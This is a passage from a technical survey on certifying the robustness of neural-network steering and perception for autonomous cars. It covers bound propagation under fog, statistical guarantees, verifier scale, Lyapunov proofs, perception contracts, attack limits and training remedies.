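The researchers verified the network on every blend of two simulated views, one clear and one degraded, with strength s ranging from 0 to 1. They had first tried a standard fog formula, which matched the simulated fog fairly well, but the network reacted to it much more strongly than to the simulated fog. They also rejected real photographs because the clear and degraded versions came from separate drives and differed in viewpoint. Rain was unsuitable because the simulator draws it with a random element that two fixed images cannot represent.

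At regular positions along the road, CROWN bounded the difference between the steering on a degraded image and the steering on the clear one, with the range of s split into 16 pieces at each position. With four pieces, one bound had been 1.07 times the tolerance. Adding pieces tightened the bounds far more than using α-CROWN did, as expected from the small example, where plain CROWN is exact with two pieces.

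They then averaged the differences over the road. A network was certified if

|(1/P) Σ Δₚ(sₚ)| ≤ 0.012

for every choice of strengths, where P is the number of positions and Δₚ(sₚ) is the steering change at position p. The tolerance is a fraction of the 70-degree steering limit and equals the 0.84 degrees from the lane-budget formula. The strength can differ from one position to the next, so the certificate also covers patchy fog.

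The arterial road had 133 positions, so testing ten strengths at each gives 10¹³³ combinations. Finding the worst one takes only 1,330 runs of the network on single images, because the average has a separate term for each position and its largest value is the average of the largest terms. Ghalan and colleagues call the combinations impossible to drive or to sample. They are right about driving, but sampling can find the worst combination without running them all. CROWN's real advantage over such sampling is that it also covers the strengths between the ten.

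### The sixteen verdicts

The researchers drove each network for three laps in each condition, always at full strength, and compared the result with the certificate. The table gives the car's largest distance from the lane centre, which can reach 0.668 metres before the car crosses a line.

| Condition | Highway, trained on clear images | Highway, trained on all conditions | Arterial, trained on clear images | Arterial, trained on all conditions |
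|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.28 m, certified | 0.12 m, certified | 0.42 m, certified | 0.40 m, certified |
| Fog | 0.40 m, certified | 0.11 m, certified | Left lane, refused | 0.59 m, refused |
| Night | Left lane, refused | 0.26 m, certified | Left lane, refused | 0.30 m, refused |
| Low sun | Left lane, refused | 0.16 m, certified | Left lane, refused | 0.67 m, certified |

The four certificates for clear weather are uninformative because they compare the clear image with itself. In ten of the other 12 cases, the verdict matched whether the car stayed in its lane. The remaining two cars were refused certificates but stayed in their lane, and no certified car left its lane.

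Loose limits did not cause those two refusals for the arterial network trained on all conditions. Some patterns of fog and darkness that varied along the road pushed the average steering change to 1.18 and 1.21 times the tolerance. No single strength applied to the whole road pushed it past the tolerance, which is why the test laps went well. The patterns are an extreme case, though, because the strength at each position has to be the one that pushes the car toward the same side.

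Some separate evidence suggests that the fog case was close to failing. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more networks of the same kind and drove them for 83 laps under a stricter limit. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it. Even the teacher used at least 70% of its room in the lane in fog.

The certificate was still a poor guide to how much room a car had left. The arterial network certified for low sun used all its room, within rounding error, while the one denied a certificate for night used less than half.

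### Whether the failures lay between the tests

The arterial network trained on clear images would have passed a check in full-strength fog, where its average steering change was 0.69 times the tolerance. At a fog strength of 0.41, the change was 1.01 times the tolerance. The difference was larger in low sun, where the change was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60. Because the car left its lane in both conditions, Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure had always existed at strengths between the test cases, although they describe the evidence as preliminary.

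The laps do not support that conclusion. The car left its lane in full fog (a strength of 1), where the calculated steering change was within tolerance. What happens at a strength of 0.41 cannot explain that failure. The study did not include laps at intermediate strengths, which it leaves for future work. The refusals therefore agreed with the laps, but for a reason unrelated to the car leaving its lane.

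If anything, these two cases show that the criterion can miss a failure at the strength the car met. The clear-trained highway network in low sun appears to be a third case, since it left the tolerance only under a pattern that varied along the road. If so, a check at full strength could predict only the two night failures out of the five.

One likely reason is that the error is averaged over a lap of about four minutes, while the tolerance assumes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds. An error of ten times the tolerance at ten successive positions, or about 16 seconds of driving, would raise the average to only 0.75 times the tolerance if the steering were perfect elsewhere. Errors in opposite directions on different bends can also cancel in the average, even though the first has already taken the car out of its lane.

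The tolerance also applies only if the car has its full 0.668 metres of room. The arterial network trained on clear images strayed up to 0.42 metres from the centre even in clear weather. By the lane-budget formula, an error 0.69 times the tolerance moves the car another 0.46 metres in 1.85 seconds, enough to cross the line if the car has already strayed far enough towards it.

The fog result is also fragile because the ratio of steering change to tolerance grows with the square of the assumed 1.85 seconds, which the researchers fitted on the highway only. Shortening that time by about a hundredth of a second would bring the fog ratio of 1.01 within tolerance. At 1.5 seconds, which they cite as a typical driver's reaction time, the fog ratio would be 0.66. The two patterns that led to refusals of cars that drove cleanly would also fall within tolerance, at about 0.8. Low sun would still exceed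 it, at 1.23, so it is stronger evidence than fog for a hidden peak.

The highway verdicts hold at 1.5 seconds, but their agreement with the laps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the laps used to fit the value came from the same road.

Finally, a blend of two images may not resemble fog of intermediate density. In the usual model of fog, when the density halves, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera rises to the square root of what it was. If 1% of the light gets through full fog, 10% gets through fog half as dense. An image blended at a strength of 0.5 keeps about 50%, so distant objects remain far too visible. The peak at 0.41 may be a real weakness or a response to images that no foggy road produces. Testing the network in simulated fog of several densities would help show which.

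### Estimating the risk by sampling

A different approach gives up certainty and estimates how often a network fails. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, ran many simulated drives and counted the share in which the car stayed within set boundaries. To get within θ of the true share, with a probability of at most γ of missing by more, the number of runs n must satisfy

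n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

With θ and γ both at 0.05, this comes to 738 runs. The number does not depend on the size of the network, which is the method's main advantage over bound propagation. But it grows quickly with the required precision, reaching about 1.8 million runs when θ is 0.001.

They tested Bayesian versions of PilotNet in CARLA. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution for its weights instead of fixed values, so it can produce a range of steering commands for one image. They approximated that distribution in three ways and trained each network to take the first exit from a roundabout in clear weather. The table gives the estimated share of safe drives across several types of weather, each to within 0.05.

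| Method | Share of safe drives |
|---|---|
| Variational inference, which fits a bell curve to each weight | 0.91 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws sample weights by simulating motion | 0.766 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off units at random | 0.58 |

Only the network using dropout scored perfectly in the weather it had trained in. Its overall score was 0.87 without rain and 0.58 when rain was included. The guarantee therefore depends on the mix of conditions in the simulator. If a real road has more rain than the test did, the 0.05 margin no longer applies, however many runs the team did.

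Sampling also finds common failures much more easily than rare ones. If one run in 10,000 leads to a crash, 738 random runs will miss it about 93% of the time. This matters most for adversarial changes, which are rare among all possible changes, but an attacker can look for them.

The same statistics can measure a network's confidence while it drives. Michelmore and colleagues sampled sets of weights and counted how many gave nearly the same steering as the chosen command. If half the sets steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, confidence is low by this measure, and the average of their commands would send the car straight into the obstacle.

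In the test, the car slowed and warned the operator when agreement fell below 0.7, and braked and handed over control below 0.6. It also slowed when a second measure of uncertainty rose. In unfamiliar conditions, the car had always hit the obstacle, but with these rules 90% of runs were safe. In familiar conditions, it never stopped unnecessarily. Safety improved because the car slowed or stopped in time, not because the network steered better. The team also had to choose the thresholds after observing how uncertainty behaved in earlier runs.

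Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) presented an earlier version of the idea in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*. They ran each image through a steering network 128 times, with different units switched off each time, and reported that disagreement between the runs changed markedly up to five seconds before a simulated crash. They called the result preliminary and gave no statistical guarantee.

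More recently, *Verifying robustness of neural networks in vision-based end-to-end autonomous driving* (Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues, 2025) gave probabilistic guarantees for driving networks when images change too slightly for people to notice. Ghalan and colleagues point out that large changes, such as a general loss of light, remain an open problem.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

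VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs verification tools on the same problems, is the best public record of what these tools can do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, rank 13 tools on 30 sets. α,β-CROWN, which combines the two refinements described earlier, won both tracks in 2026.

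The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to another 1,182. A deliberately simple entry that used CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting proved only 544, so splitting accounts for much of the progress on hard problems. These totals are weak evidence about cars, because researchers choose problems that the tools have some chance of solving within a time limit. Four of the problem sets illustrate the sizes involved.

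| Network | Weights | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every pixel value, by up to 1/255 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | Every pixel value |
| Image generator joined to a distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million | Five numbers |
| VGGNet16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image |

This list includes networks that the tools attempted to verify, even if they did not solve every problem. The number of weights is also a poor measure of difficulty. The image generator produces pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier varies only that distance and four numbers describing the surroundings. As with the fog blend, having few inputs makes a larger network manageable.

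When every pixel can change, verification can run out of time even on much smaller networks. For another set of problems, the organisers took six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images. Widening one of the CIFAR-10 networks, which take images only 32 pixels a side, raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%.

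Researchers have also had to simplify the networks most relevant to driving. For an object detection problem, they replaced most of YOLOv2, a widely used detector, with a much smaller network that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. Their vision transformers have two or three layers and label only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Another set of problems tests whether moving a camera by around a hundredth of a millimetre can change a classifier's answer.

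Verifiers can also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure, while a tool with a late programming error had 955. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that other software can check.

The networks that drive cars in current research are very large compared with these limits. UniAD has over 100 million weights, and Alpamayo R1 has 10 billion, more than 130,000 times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Carmakers seldom publish comparable figures, but *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) examined a network Audi developed to choose the car's next waypoint, and noted that such networks can contain millions of units. The largest network that Ghalan and colleagues verified has about 102,000 units, close to the number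 in PilotNet.

The work on Audi's network handled the network's size by focusing on the layers close to the output. This makes the calculation much smaller, but the result holds only if the values entering those layers stay within an assumed range. Fog or a painted line on the road could push the values outside that range, so the car would need to check them while driving.

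## Proving that the driven car stays on its path

A limit on a network's output covers one set of images at a time, but each output affects the next image. A proof that the car stays on its path must also cover this loop. Control engineers have long had methods for proving that such a loop settles. Researchers have adapted these methods to small networks that steer from a few measurements and, less completely, to networks that rely on a camera.

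### A quantity that keeps falling

Two recent studies of certified steering use nearly the same model of a vehicle following a circular path. The vehicle's state has only two numbers, its sideways distance d from the path in metres and the angle θ between its heading and the path in radians. They change at the rates

d′ = v sin θ

θ′ = vu/l − v cos θ/(r − d)

where v is the speed, l the distance between the axles, r the radius of the path and u the tangent of the front-wheel angle. According to the first equation, a vehicle that points away from the path moves away from it. In the second, the heading error changes when the steering turns the vehicle faster or slower than the path bends. The studies set the speed at 2 metres per second, the axle distance at 1 metre and the radius at 10 metres, so the vehicle is small and moves at a slow jog.

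A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state. It is zero when the vehicle is on the path with the right heading, positive everywhere else, and lower after every time step. On a straight road with small angles, suppose the controller steers by u = −(ad + bθ), correcting for both distance and heading. A natural candidate is

V = (a/l)d² + θ²

and its rate of change works out as −(2vb/l)θ². If b is zero, V never changes, which matches the endless swinging of a car whose controller ignores its heading. If b is positive, V falls whenever the vehicle is at an angle to the road. It stops falling for an instant when the vehicle is off centre but parallel to the road, and adding a small multiple of dθ to V removes even these pauses.

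The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the vehicle ends up on its path. Steering has a limited range, so this region may not include every state, and a proof usually covers only part of it. Even if V falls everywhere inside a box of states, the vehicle might step out of the box into unchecked states. The usual solution is to find the lowest value of V in a strip around the box that is too wide for the vehicle to cross in one step. A vehicle that starts in the box with V below this value cannot enter the strip, because V would have to rise. It therefore stays in the box, where V keeps falling.

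### Replacing each activation with an inequality

When a neural network does the steering, the hard part is showing that V falls for every state without testing the states one by one. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) does this by replacing each activation function (the nonlinear step inside a unit, such as a ReLU) with an inequality that the function always satisfies. LipSDP uses a similar idea to bound a network's slope.

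Take the activation tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Its graph lies between two straight lines through the origin, one with slope 0 and one with slope 1. If v is the input to a unit and w its output, then

(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0

with α = 0 and β = 1. Over a limited range of inputs the lower line can be steeper. If v stays between −1 and 1, α can rise to 0.76.

A controller with one unit shows why the limited range matters. Suppose it changes a car's sideways offset y to y − 0.5·tanh(y) at each step. With α = 0, the inequality also allows a controller that outputs zero and leaves the car where it is, so we can't use it to prove that the car returns to the centre. Within one metre of the centre, α is 0.76, and each step multiplies the offset by a number between 0.5 and 0.62. Out to ten metres, α is 0.1, and the inequality guarantees a reduction of only 5% per step.

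For a network with many units, Yin and colleagues choose V so that its level sets are ellipses. They then search for such a V, together with a non-negative multiplier λ for each unit, that satisfies

V(next state) − V(state) + Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

for every state away from equilibrium and every choice of the w's, with all quantities measured from their equilibrium values. For the real network the sum cannot be negative, so V must fall. Because everything in the inequality is quadratic, a standard optimiser can search for V and the multipliers efficiently.

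The α's are valid only while the inputs to the units stay in range, and the inputs stay in range only if the car stays near its path. Yin and colleagues avoid circular reasoning by adding a second condition, which requires the ellipse to lie inside the set of states that keep the first layer's inputs within their assumed limits. Bound propagation then gives the limits for the later layers. A car that starts in the ellipse satisfies the inequalities, so V falls and the car is still in the ellipse at the next step.

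This first theorem requires the vehicle's motion to be linear. A second theorem allows for time delays and motion that the model leaves out. Yin and colleagues apply their method to a network trained to control a vehicle's sideways motion when the steering hardware's response is uncertain.

Many functions other than the real network also satisfy the inequalities, so a proof may fail for a stable network. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses a method with the same loss of precision to obtain a problem that an optimiser can solve. Large networks are a further obstacle because the matrix in the main condition has a row and a column for every unit. For a PilotNet-like network with 107,000 ReLUs, it would have over 11 billion entries.

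### Certified path tracking

A Lyapunov function that must fall at every step can be hard to find, even for a stable vehicle. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, require only that a weighted average of V over the next M steps be lower than V now:

(1/M) Σ σᵢV(state after i steps) < V(state)

The weights σᵢ are non-negative and average at least 1, so at least one of the next M values must be lower than the current one. Repeating the argument from that step gives a sequence of values that falls toward zero.

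A one-step proof can fail to show that a stable system is stable. In one of their examples, a controller for a simple unstable system minimises future costs, weighting each step γ times as much as the one before. With this controller, the system is stable whenever γ exceeds 1/3, but a standard recipe for building a one-step Lyapunov function proves this only for γ above 0.81. Looking two steps ahead lowers the limit to 0.62, and longer horizons bring it close to 1/3.

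For path tracking, the team trained a small steering network together with its Lyapunov function and checked the result with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition. The states studied covered positions up to 3 metres to each side of the path and headings up to 3 radians either way, an area of 36 metre-radians. The one-step method certified an area of 21.81. Using two steps raised this to 23.42, and three steps raised it to 23.93, about 10% more than one step, but verification took longer. On an inverted pendulum, a standard balancing problem, three steps more than doubled the certified area.

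The multi-step proof also gives a weaker guarantee, because a vehicle that starts in the certified region may leave it for a step or two before returning. The verifier confirms that the vehicle stays in the larger box, but that box extends 3 metres to the side, far outside a lane with 0.668 metres of room.

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) kept the one-step condition but changed the form of V. Some of their networks are positive away from the path by construction, so the verifier only has to check that V falls. It divides the box into cells and calculates an upper limit on the change in V in each cell. After certifying the original box, they added rings of states around it, without retraining, until verification failed. The table gives average certified areas from five runs for four of the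 six types of function they tested.

| Form of V | Original box | After enlarging the box |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic formula, no network | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Network with upper and lower limits built in | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Network with a convex (bowl-like) shape | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Ordinary network | 9.8 | 16.0 |

The plain quadratic formula, which control engineers used long before neural networks, certified by far the largest area once the box grew. The network with built-in limits did best on the pendulum, so neither is better for every system. These areas are not strictly comparable with those of Long and colleagues, who trained their controllers differently and whose heading equation, as printed, omits the speed from its last term.

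Ledesma Martin and Pauli excluded a small area around the path itself, where V changes too little for reliable numerical checks, and they acknowledge that the result does not prove that the car converges to the exact path. This should matter little in a lane if the excluded area is small, because a car that stays within a few centimetres of the centre is safe.

A large certified area is of limited use to a driver because it includes vehicles that point almost backwards (3 radians is 172 degrees) and allows wide swings on the way back to the path. Proving that a car stays in its lane requires a level set of V that fits inside the lane. Shrinking an ellipse from 3 metres on each side to 0.668 metres, while keeping its shape, leaves a twentieth of its area.

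More importantly, these controllers receive the distance d and heading θ directly. Those of Ledesma Martin and Pauli have 177 weights and two inputs, far fewer than even DAVE-2. In a real car, something has to supply these values, and if a perception module does, they will sometimes be wrong.

### Adding a camera

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, proved a guarantee for a loop with a camera in it. They treat the perception module as a sensor whose error depends on where the car is. Their argument rests on the following premises:

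- The vehicle's motion is linear and known, apart from disturbances of limited size.
- The vehicle's state determines the camera image. Lighting and weather do not change it.
- At the states in the training data, the perception error is at most R.
- Within a radius r of a training state, the error grows by at most S for each unit of distance from that state.
- A linear controller turns the perceived positions into commands. Perception errors of size e can move the vehicle by at most Ge from where it would otherwise be.

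Let ρ be the furthest that the vehicle would stray from the training states if its perception were perfect, D the furthest it strays with real perception, and e the largest perception error. The premises then give two inequalities:

e ≤ R + SD

D ≤ ρ + Ge

The first means that perception works near the training data, and the second that the vehicle stays near the training data if perception works. Substituting one into the other gives

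D ≤ (ρ + GR)/(1 − GS)

e ≤ (R + Sρ)/(1 − GS)

as long as GS is below 1 and the limit on D does not exceed r. (The theorem as printed has ρ instead of Sρ in the last formula, but the proof leads to this version.)

Suppose R is 0.05 metres, ρ is 0.1 metres, G is 2 and r is 0.5 metres. If S is 0.2, so that the perception error grows by 0.2 metres for each metre from the training data, the vehicle stays within 0.33 metres of that data and its perception error stays below 0.12 metres. If S doubles to 0.4, the limit on D rises to 1 metre. This exceeds r, the radius in which the premises hold, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though perception at the training states is as accurate as before.

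The condition on GS can be stricter than necessary. In the small loop with k = 0.5, G is 1, so the theorem requires the slope error s to lie between −1 and 1, but the car returns to its path for any s between −1 and 3. The lower limit is exact, because at s = −1 the estimate is always zero and the car never corrects its position. Dean and colleagues prove a similar result for a whole class of systems. If a designer knows the size of the slope but not its direction, then once the condition fails, some error function of that size will prevent the vehicle from settling.

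Engineers have to estimate S to apply the theorem. Dean and colleagues do so by sampling states densely around each training state and taking the steepest observed growth in error, plus a margin. The number of samples depends on the number of state variables, not the number of pixels, which is a great advantage over methods that let every pixel vary. With a grid spacing of a tenth of the radius, their formula requires 100 samples around each training state for two state variables and 10,000 for four. But the margin depends on a local Lipschitz constant of the error, which is also unknown, so the estimate is a proven limit only if the value used for that constant is right.

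S measures how the error changes as the vehicle moves, so it covers only images that the road and camera produce in fixed conditions. It does not capture the sensitivity that an attacker exploits. A network with a small S could still fail in fog or under a faint adversarial pattern. Dean and colleagues note that the results extend to image noise if the perception module's response to it is bounded, but that bound is another assumption.

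The tests of the method used dashboard images from CARLA, with perception from a simple convolutional network in one case and from matching images to a stored map in another. Controllers designed with the extra condition kept the vehicle near the training data. Standard controllers, which treat perception errors as ordinary noise, drove it away from the data until perception failed. However, the simulated vehicle moved, unlike a car, as a point that the controller could push independently in two directions. This satisfies the premise of linear motion but avoids the main difficulty of steering.

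Later work, which Miao and colleagues summarise, builds limits on perception error into a measurement-robust barrier function. A barrier function measures how much room is left before the car becomes unsafe, and the controller may use up only a set share of that room at each step. If the share is half and the car measures its offset as 0.4 metres, then with perfect measurement it has 0.268 metres left and may move outward by 0.134. If the measurement can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the controller must assume an offset of 0.5 and may move outward by only 0.084. Once the possible error exceeds 0.668 metres, no movement satisfies the rule for both sides of the lane. The method needs a reliable limit on perception error, and it makes the car more cautious as that limit grows.

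### Perception contracts

A single limit on perception error does not distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. If a car is at the left edge of its lane, an estimate that puts it further left makes it steer back too hard, while one that puts it on the right makes it steer off the road. A perception contract makes this distinction by listing the acceptable outputs for each true state.

Let R now stand for a set of safe states. A contract M assigns a set of outputs M(x) to each state x in R and must meet two conditions. Conformance requires the real perception module's output to lie in M(x) for every state x in R and every environment under consideration. Correctness requires the car's next state to still be in R whenever the car is in state x and the controller receives an output in M(x). If both conditions hold, a car that starts in R never leaves it.

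The small loop shows what a contract looks like. With k = 0.5, the car's next offset is y − 0.5ŷ, and R contains all offsets up to 0.668 metres on either side. Correctness then allows any estimate between

2(y − 0.668) and 2(y + 0.668)

When the car is at the centre, the estimate of its position can be wrong by up to 1.336 metres in either direction. When the car is at the left edge, the estimate can be up to 2 metres too far left, but it must not put the car to the right of the centre. A single limit for all positions would have to be 0.668 metres, which would reject many perception modules that keep the car in its lane.

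Unlike the theorem of Dean and colleagues, a contract requires neither linear motion nor an error that changes smoothly. Correctness involves only the controller and the vehicle, so ordinary verification software can check it without analyzing the perception network's weights or input pixels.

Hsieh and colleagues used this division to verify a camera-based lane-keeping system. According to Miao and colleagues, the contract was a piecewise affine function, which divides the possible states into regions and sets the range of acceptable outputs in each with a linear rule. Hsieh's team built the contract from data and proved correctness by analysing the control program. They could only test conformance, which they did by comparing the contract with recorded pairs of states and perception outputs.

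### Correcting perception while driving

A contract starts from the true state, which is unknown while the car is moving, so Miao and colleagues invert it. Given an output ŷ from the perception module, they look for the set of all true states that could have produced it. They choose the riskiest state in that set that also lies in R, and give the controller the reading that a perfect sensor would produce there. If the camera estimates that the car ahead is 20 metres away but the true distance could be 14 to 25 metres, the controller acts as if it were 14.

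Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays in R if two conditions hold. The perception module must conform to the contract, and any command that keeps a riskier state safe must also keep every less risky state safe. The second condition is reasonable for following distance, because braking hard enough for a short gap is also hard enough for a longer one. It is much less reasonable for position in the lane. A move of 0.3 metres to the right helps a car 0.6 metres left of centre, but takes a car 0.5 metres right of centre over the line. If the possible states lie on both sides of the lane, correcting for the one furthest from the centre may steer the car the wrong way. Miao and colleagues say they tuned their measure of risk by trial to satisfy the second condition.

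The correction was tested in CARLA on adaptive cruise control combined with lane keeping. One network detected the vehicle ahead and another detected the lane lines. The 54 scenarios covered every combination of three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The car drove safely in all 54 with perfect perception, but with real perception it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. In the other 45, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane.

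The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios (73%) safe, and all nine that were already safe stayed safe. The corrected drives took on average 2.8% longer than drives with perfect perception, so the car did not stay safe merely by crawling or stopping.

The team trained a small Bayesian network to infer the possible states, using about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs from three hours of simulated driving. In scenarios outside the training data, the true state fell within the inferred set 91.2% of the time. Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 failed scenarios and attributed all the failures to moments when the true state fell outside the inferred set.

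That explanation is probably incomplete. If each reading independently has an 8.8% chance of breaking the contract, a drive with 100 readings has about one chance in 10,000 of containing no violations. Errors in real drives come in clusters, which improves the odds, but many of the successful drives probably contained violations too. The results also depended heavily on the controller. With the same perception networks and the same correction, 15 of 15 unsafe scenarios were made safe with the simplest steering method, 12 of 15 with the second and 6 of 15 with the third. Some controllers evidently tolerate a broken contract better than others, which the theorem does not cover.

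### Why the proof remains conditional

The main objection to these proofs is that the step involving the camera relies on samples. A theorem establishes that the car is safe if the perception module conforms, but testing shows only that the module conformed on the images tried. The network can still fail between two tested inputs, so the earlier problem with checking steering commands now applies to checking conformance.

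Statistical testing can limit the estimated failure rate but can't prove that it is zero. If 10,000 independent, randomly chosen images all conform, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 images from the same conditions would fail. At 30 frames a second, that still allows up to about 32 failures an hour, and the estimate applies only to conditions like those of the test.

The same objection applies to the growth rate S in the theorem of Dean and colleagues. In the correction study, it applies even to the controller, because Miao and colleagues treat the 54 safe drives with perfect perception as an indication that their controllers keep the car in R. They also calculated R only approximately.

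Engineers could try to use bound propagation to prove conformance, but they would need a mathematical description of every image the camera might produce in a given state, such as a simulator or an image-generating network. The proof would cover the road only as well as that description does, so engineers would be replacing an untested assumption about perception with an untested assumption about the images.

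A conditional proof is still more useful than an ordinary offline test, which counts harmless and dangerous errors alike. A contract identifies which errors are dangerous at each position in the lane, so engineers can test a perception module for those errors on recorded images. If the car later fails, they can check whether perception violated the contract or the rest of the proof contains a mistake. The recordings need to include images taken when the car is near the edge of the lane, where the contract is strictest and normal driving provides few images.

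### When an attacker chooses the errors

Random samples are even weaker evidence of safety under attack. One response is to assume an attack of limited size at every time step and prove that the car survives it. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, combine bound propagation with control theory to do this:

1. Assume that the network's inputs always stay within certain limits.
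2. Use bound propagation to find limits on its commands for all such inputs.
3. Calculate how far those commands, together with the worst permitted attack, could move the system and hence change the inputs.
4. If the new inputs stay within the limits assumed at the start, the assumption holds at every later step as well.

The method does not require the network to be smooth or even continuous. On a cart that balances a pole, it gave results five times better than a proof based on a Lipschitz constant. The team also designed an attack that found weaknesses extensive random simulation had missed. However, their network read a few measurements of the cart and pole, and the attack altered those measurements rather than a camera image.

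A defence that relies on spotting unusual readings has a fundamental weakness if nothing limits how far the attacker can shift the perceived position. Suppose a car drives along the centre of a straight lane, and an attacker replaces its camera images with views from a car pointing one degree too far left. The network steers right until the images show the car pointing straight ahead. The real car now points one degree to the right and drifts toward the line. The attacker keeps adjusting the images to hide the drift, so they show a car returning to the centre after a small disturbance.

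In the linear model of the car, the false images and the steering commands match that harmless event exactly, even though the real car crosses the line. A gyroscope would not detect the attack either, because the real car turns by the same one degree as the car in the images.

Khazraei and Pajic derive limits of this kind for perception-based control in general. Roughly, an attacker who knows the vehicle's state accurately enough can push it into danger while keeping the chance of detection as low as desired, whatever statistical test the detector uses. The most vulnerable systems diverge quickly when left alone but settle quickly under normal control, because fast settling removes the initial discrepancy sooner and fast divergence does the damage sooner. By this measure, a car in a lane is less vulnerable than an unstable aircraft, since the car's drift grows only in proportion to the distance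 it travels.

Such an attacker needs to know where the car is and to supply a convincing false image for every frame, which a sticker or a painted line cannot do. A sensor outside the attacker's control that measures position relative to the road, such as a LiDAR that detects the kerb, would reveal the drift. But the attacker may not have to replace the whole image if the perception network is so sensitive that a faint pattern could shift its estimate of the car's position by the required amount. The proof of Wang, Weng and Daniel applies to a camera only after someone has converted a limit on pixel changes into a limit on that shift, and a more sensitive network makes the limit on the shift larger.

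## What reduces instability, and at what cost

If networks are sensitive partly because they rely on fragile cues in their training images, changing those images should make them more stable. When some training images are blurred or snowy, cues that blur or snow destroys will predict steering less reliably, so training should give those cues less weight.

### Training on perturbed images

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested this remedy on the Volkswagen Passat from their road tests. They made one altered copy of each training image, with a perturbation of random type and severity, and trained the steering network further on the originals and copies together. They then drove the car along the full length of the street three times each with the original and retrained networks, in normal conditions and in four real disturbances.

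| Condition | Original network: runs completed | Where its failed runs ended (share of route) | Retrained network: runs completed | Retrained network's average cross-track error, relative to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 14% lower |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 42% and 62% | 3 of 3 | 34% lower |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 43% to 60% | 3 of 3 | 25% lower |
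| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 13%, 14% and 67% | 3 of 3 | 46% lower |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 35% to 61% | 3 of 3 | 16% lower |

For any one condition, a score of 3 to 0 could be luck. If the two networks were equally good, the score would favour the retrained one this strongly about one time in 20. Across the four disturbances the score was 12 to 1, which would almost never happen by luck. The team lists heavy cloud as a test condition but gives no results for it.

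The remedy required twice the training data and some extra training. It did not worsen normal driving, and the retrained network steered more smoothly there. The altered copies did not have to look realistic to help.

The main limitation is that both networks trained and drove on the same street, so the gain may not carry over to other roads. The team also did not train a third network on unaltered images for as long as the retrained one, so extra training may account for part of the improvement. The perturbations included digital versions of glare and raindrops, so the wet road came closest to being a new condition. Nobody tested the retrained network against an attacker.

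Earlier evidence came from offline tests and simulation. Shen, Zheng and colleagues looked for the perturbation strengths at which a steering network did worst and trained it on those (*Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, 2021). They reported improvements of up to 87% on images with multiple perturbations and up to 77% on images with kinds of perturbation the network had not trained on. In the simulations of Ghalan and colleagues, the networks trained on mixed weather stayed in their lanes in fog, darkness and low sun, while those trained only on clear images mostly did not.

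### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training replaces the random perturbation with the most harmful one. It looks for weights θ that achieve

min over θ of (1/n) Σ max L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ))

where L is the error, yᵢ is the correct output for image xᵢ, and the inner maximum covers every change δᵢ of size ε or less. In practice, an attack of a few steps finds a damaging δᵢ for each image, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting error. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the attack.

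For the linear steering model described earlier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the largest possible steering error is

|y − s| + ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where s is the steering on the unaltered image. The second term is the sum of many small effects that makes such a model fragile, so adversarial training attacks the cause directly. The formula also shows where the cost comes from. Halving every weight halves the second term, but it also halves the model's response to every bend.

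*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) tested how adversarial training affects accuracy on a small wheeled robot that followed a person. One network watched for hand gestures that switched the robot on and off. With ordinary training, it misread two gestures over seven test scenarios. Adversarial training against changes of one grey level left the count at two, but training against changes of two grey levels, which are too small for people to see, raised it to 18.

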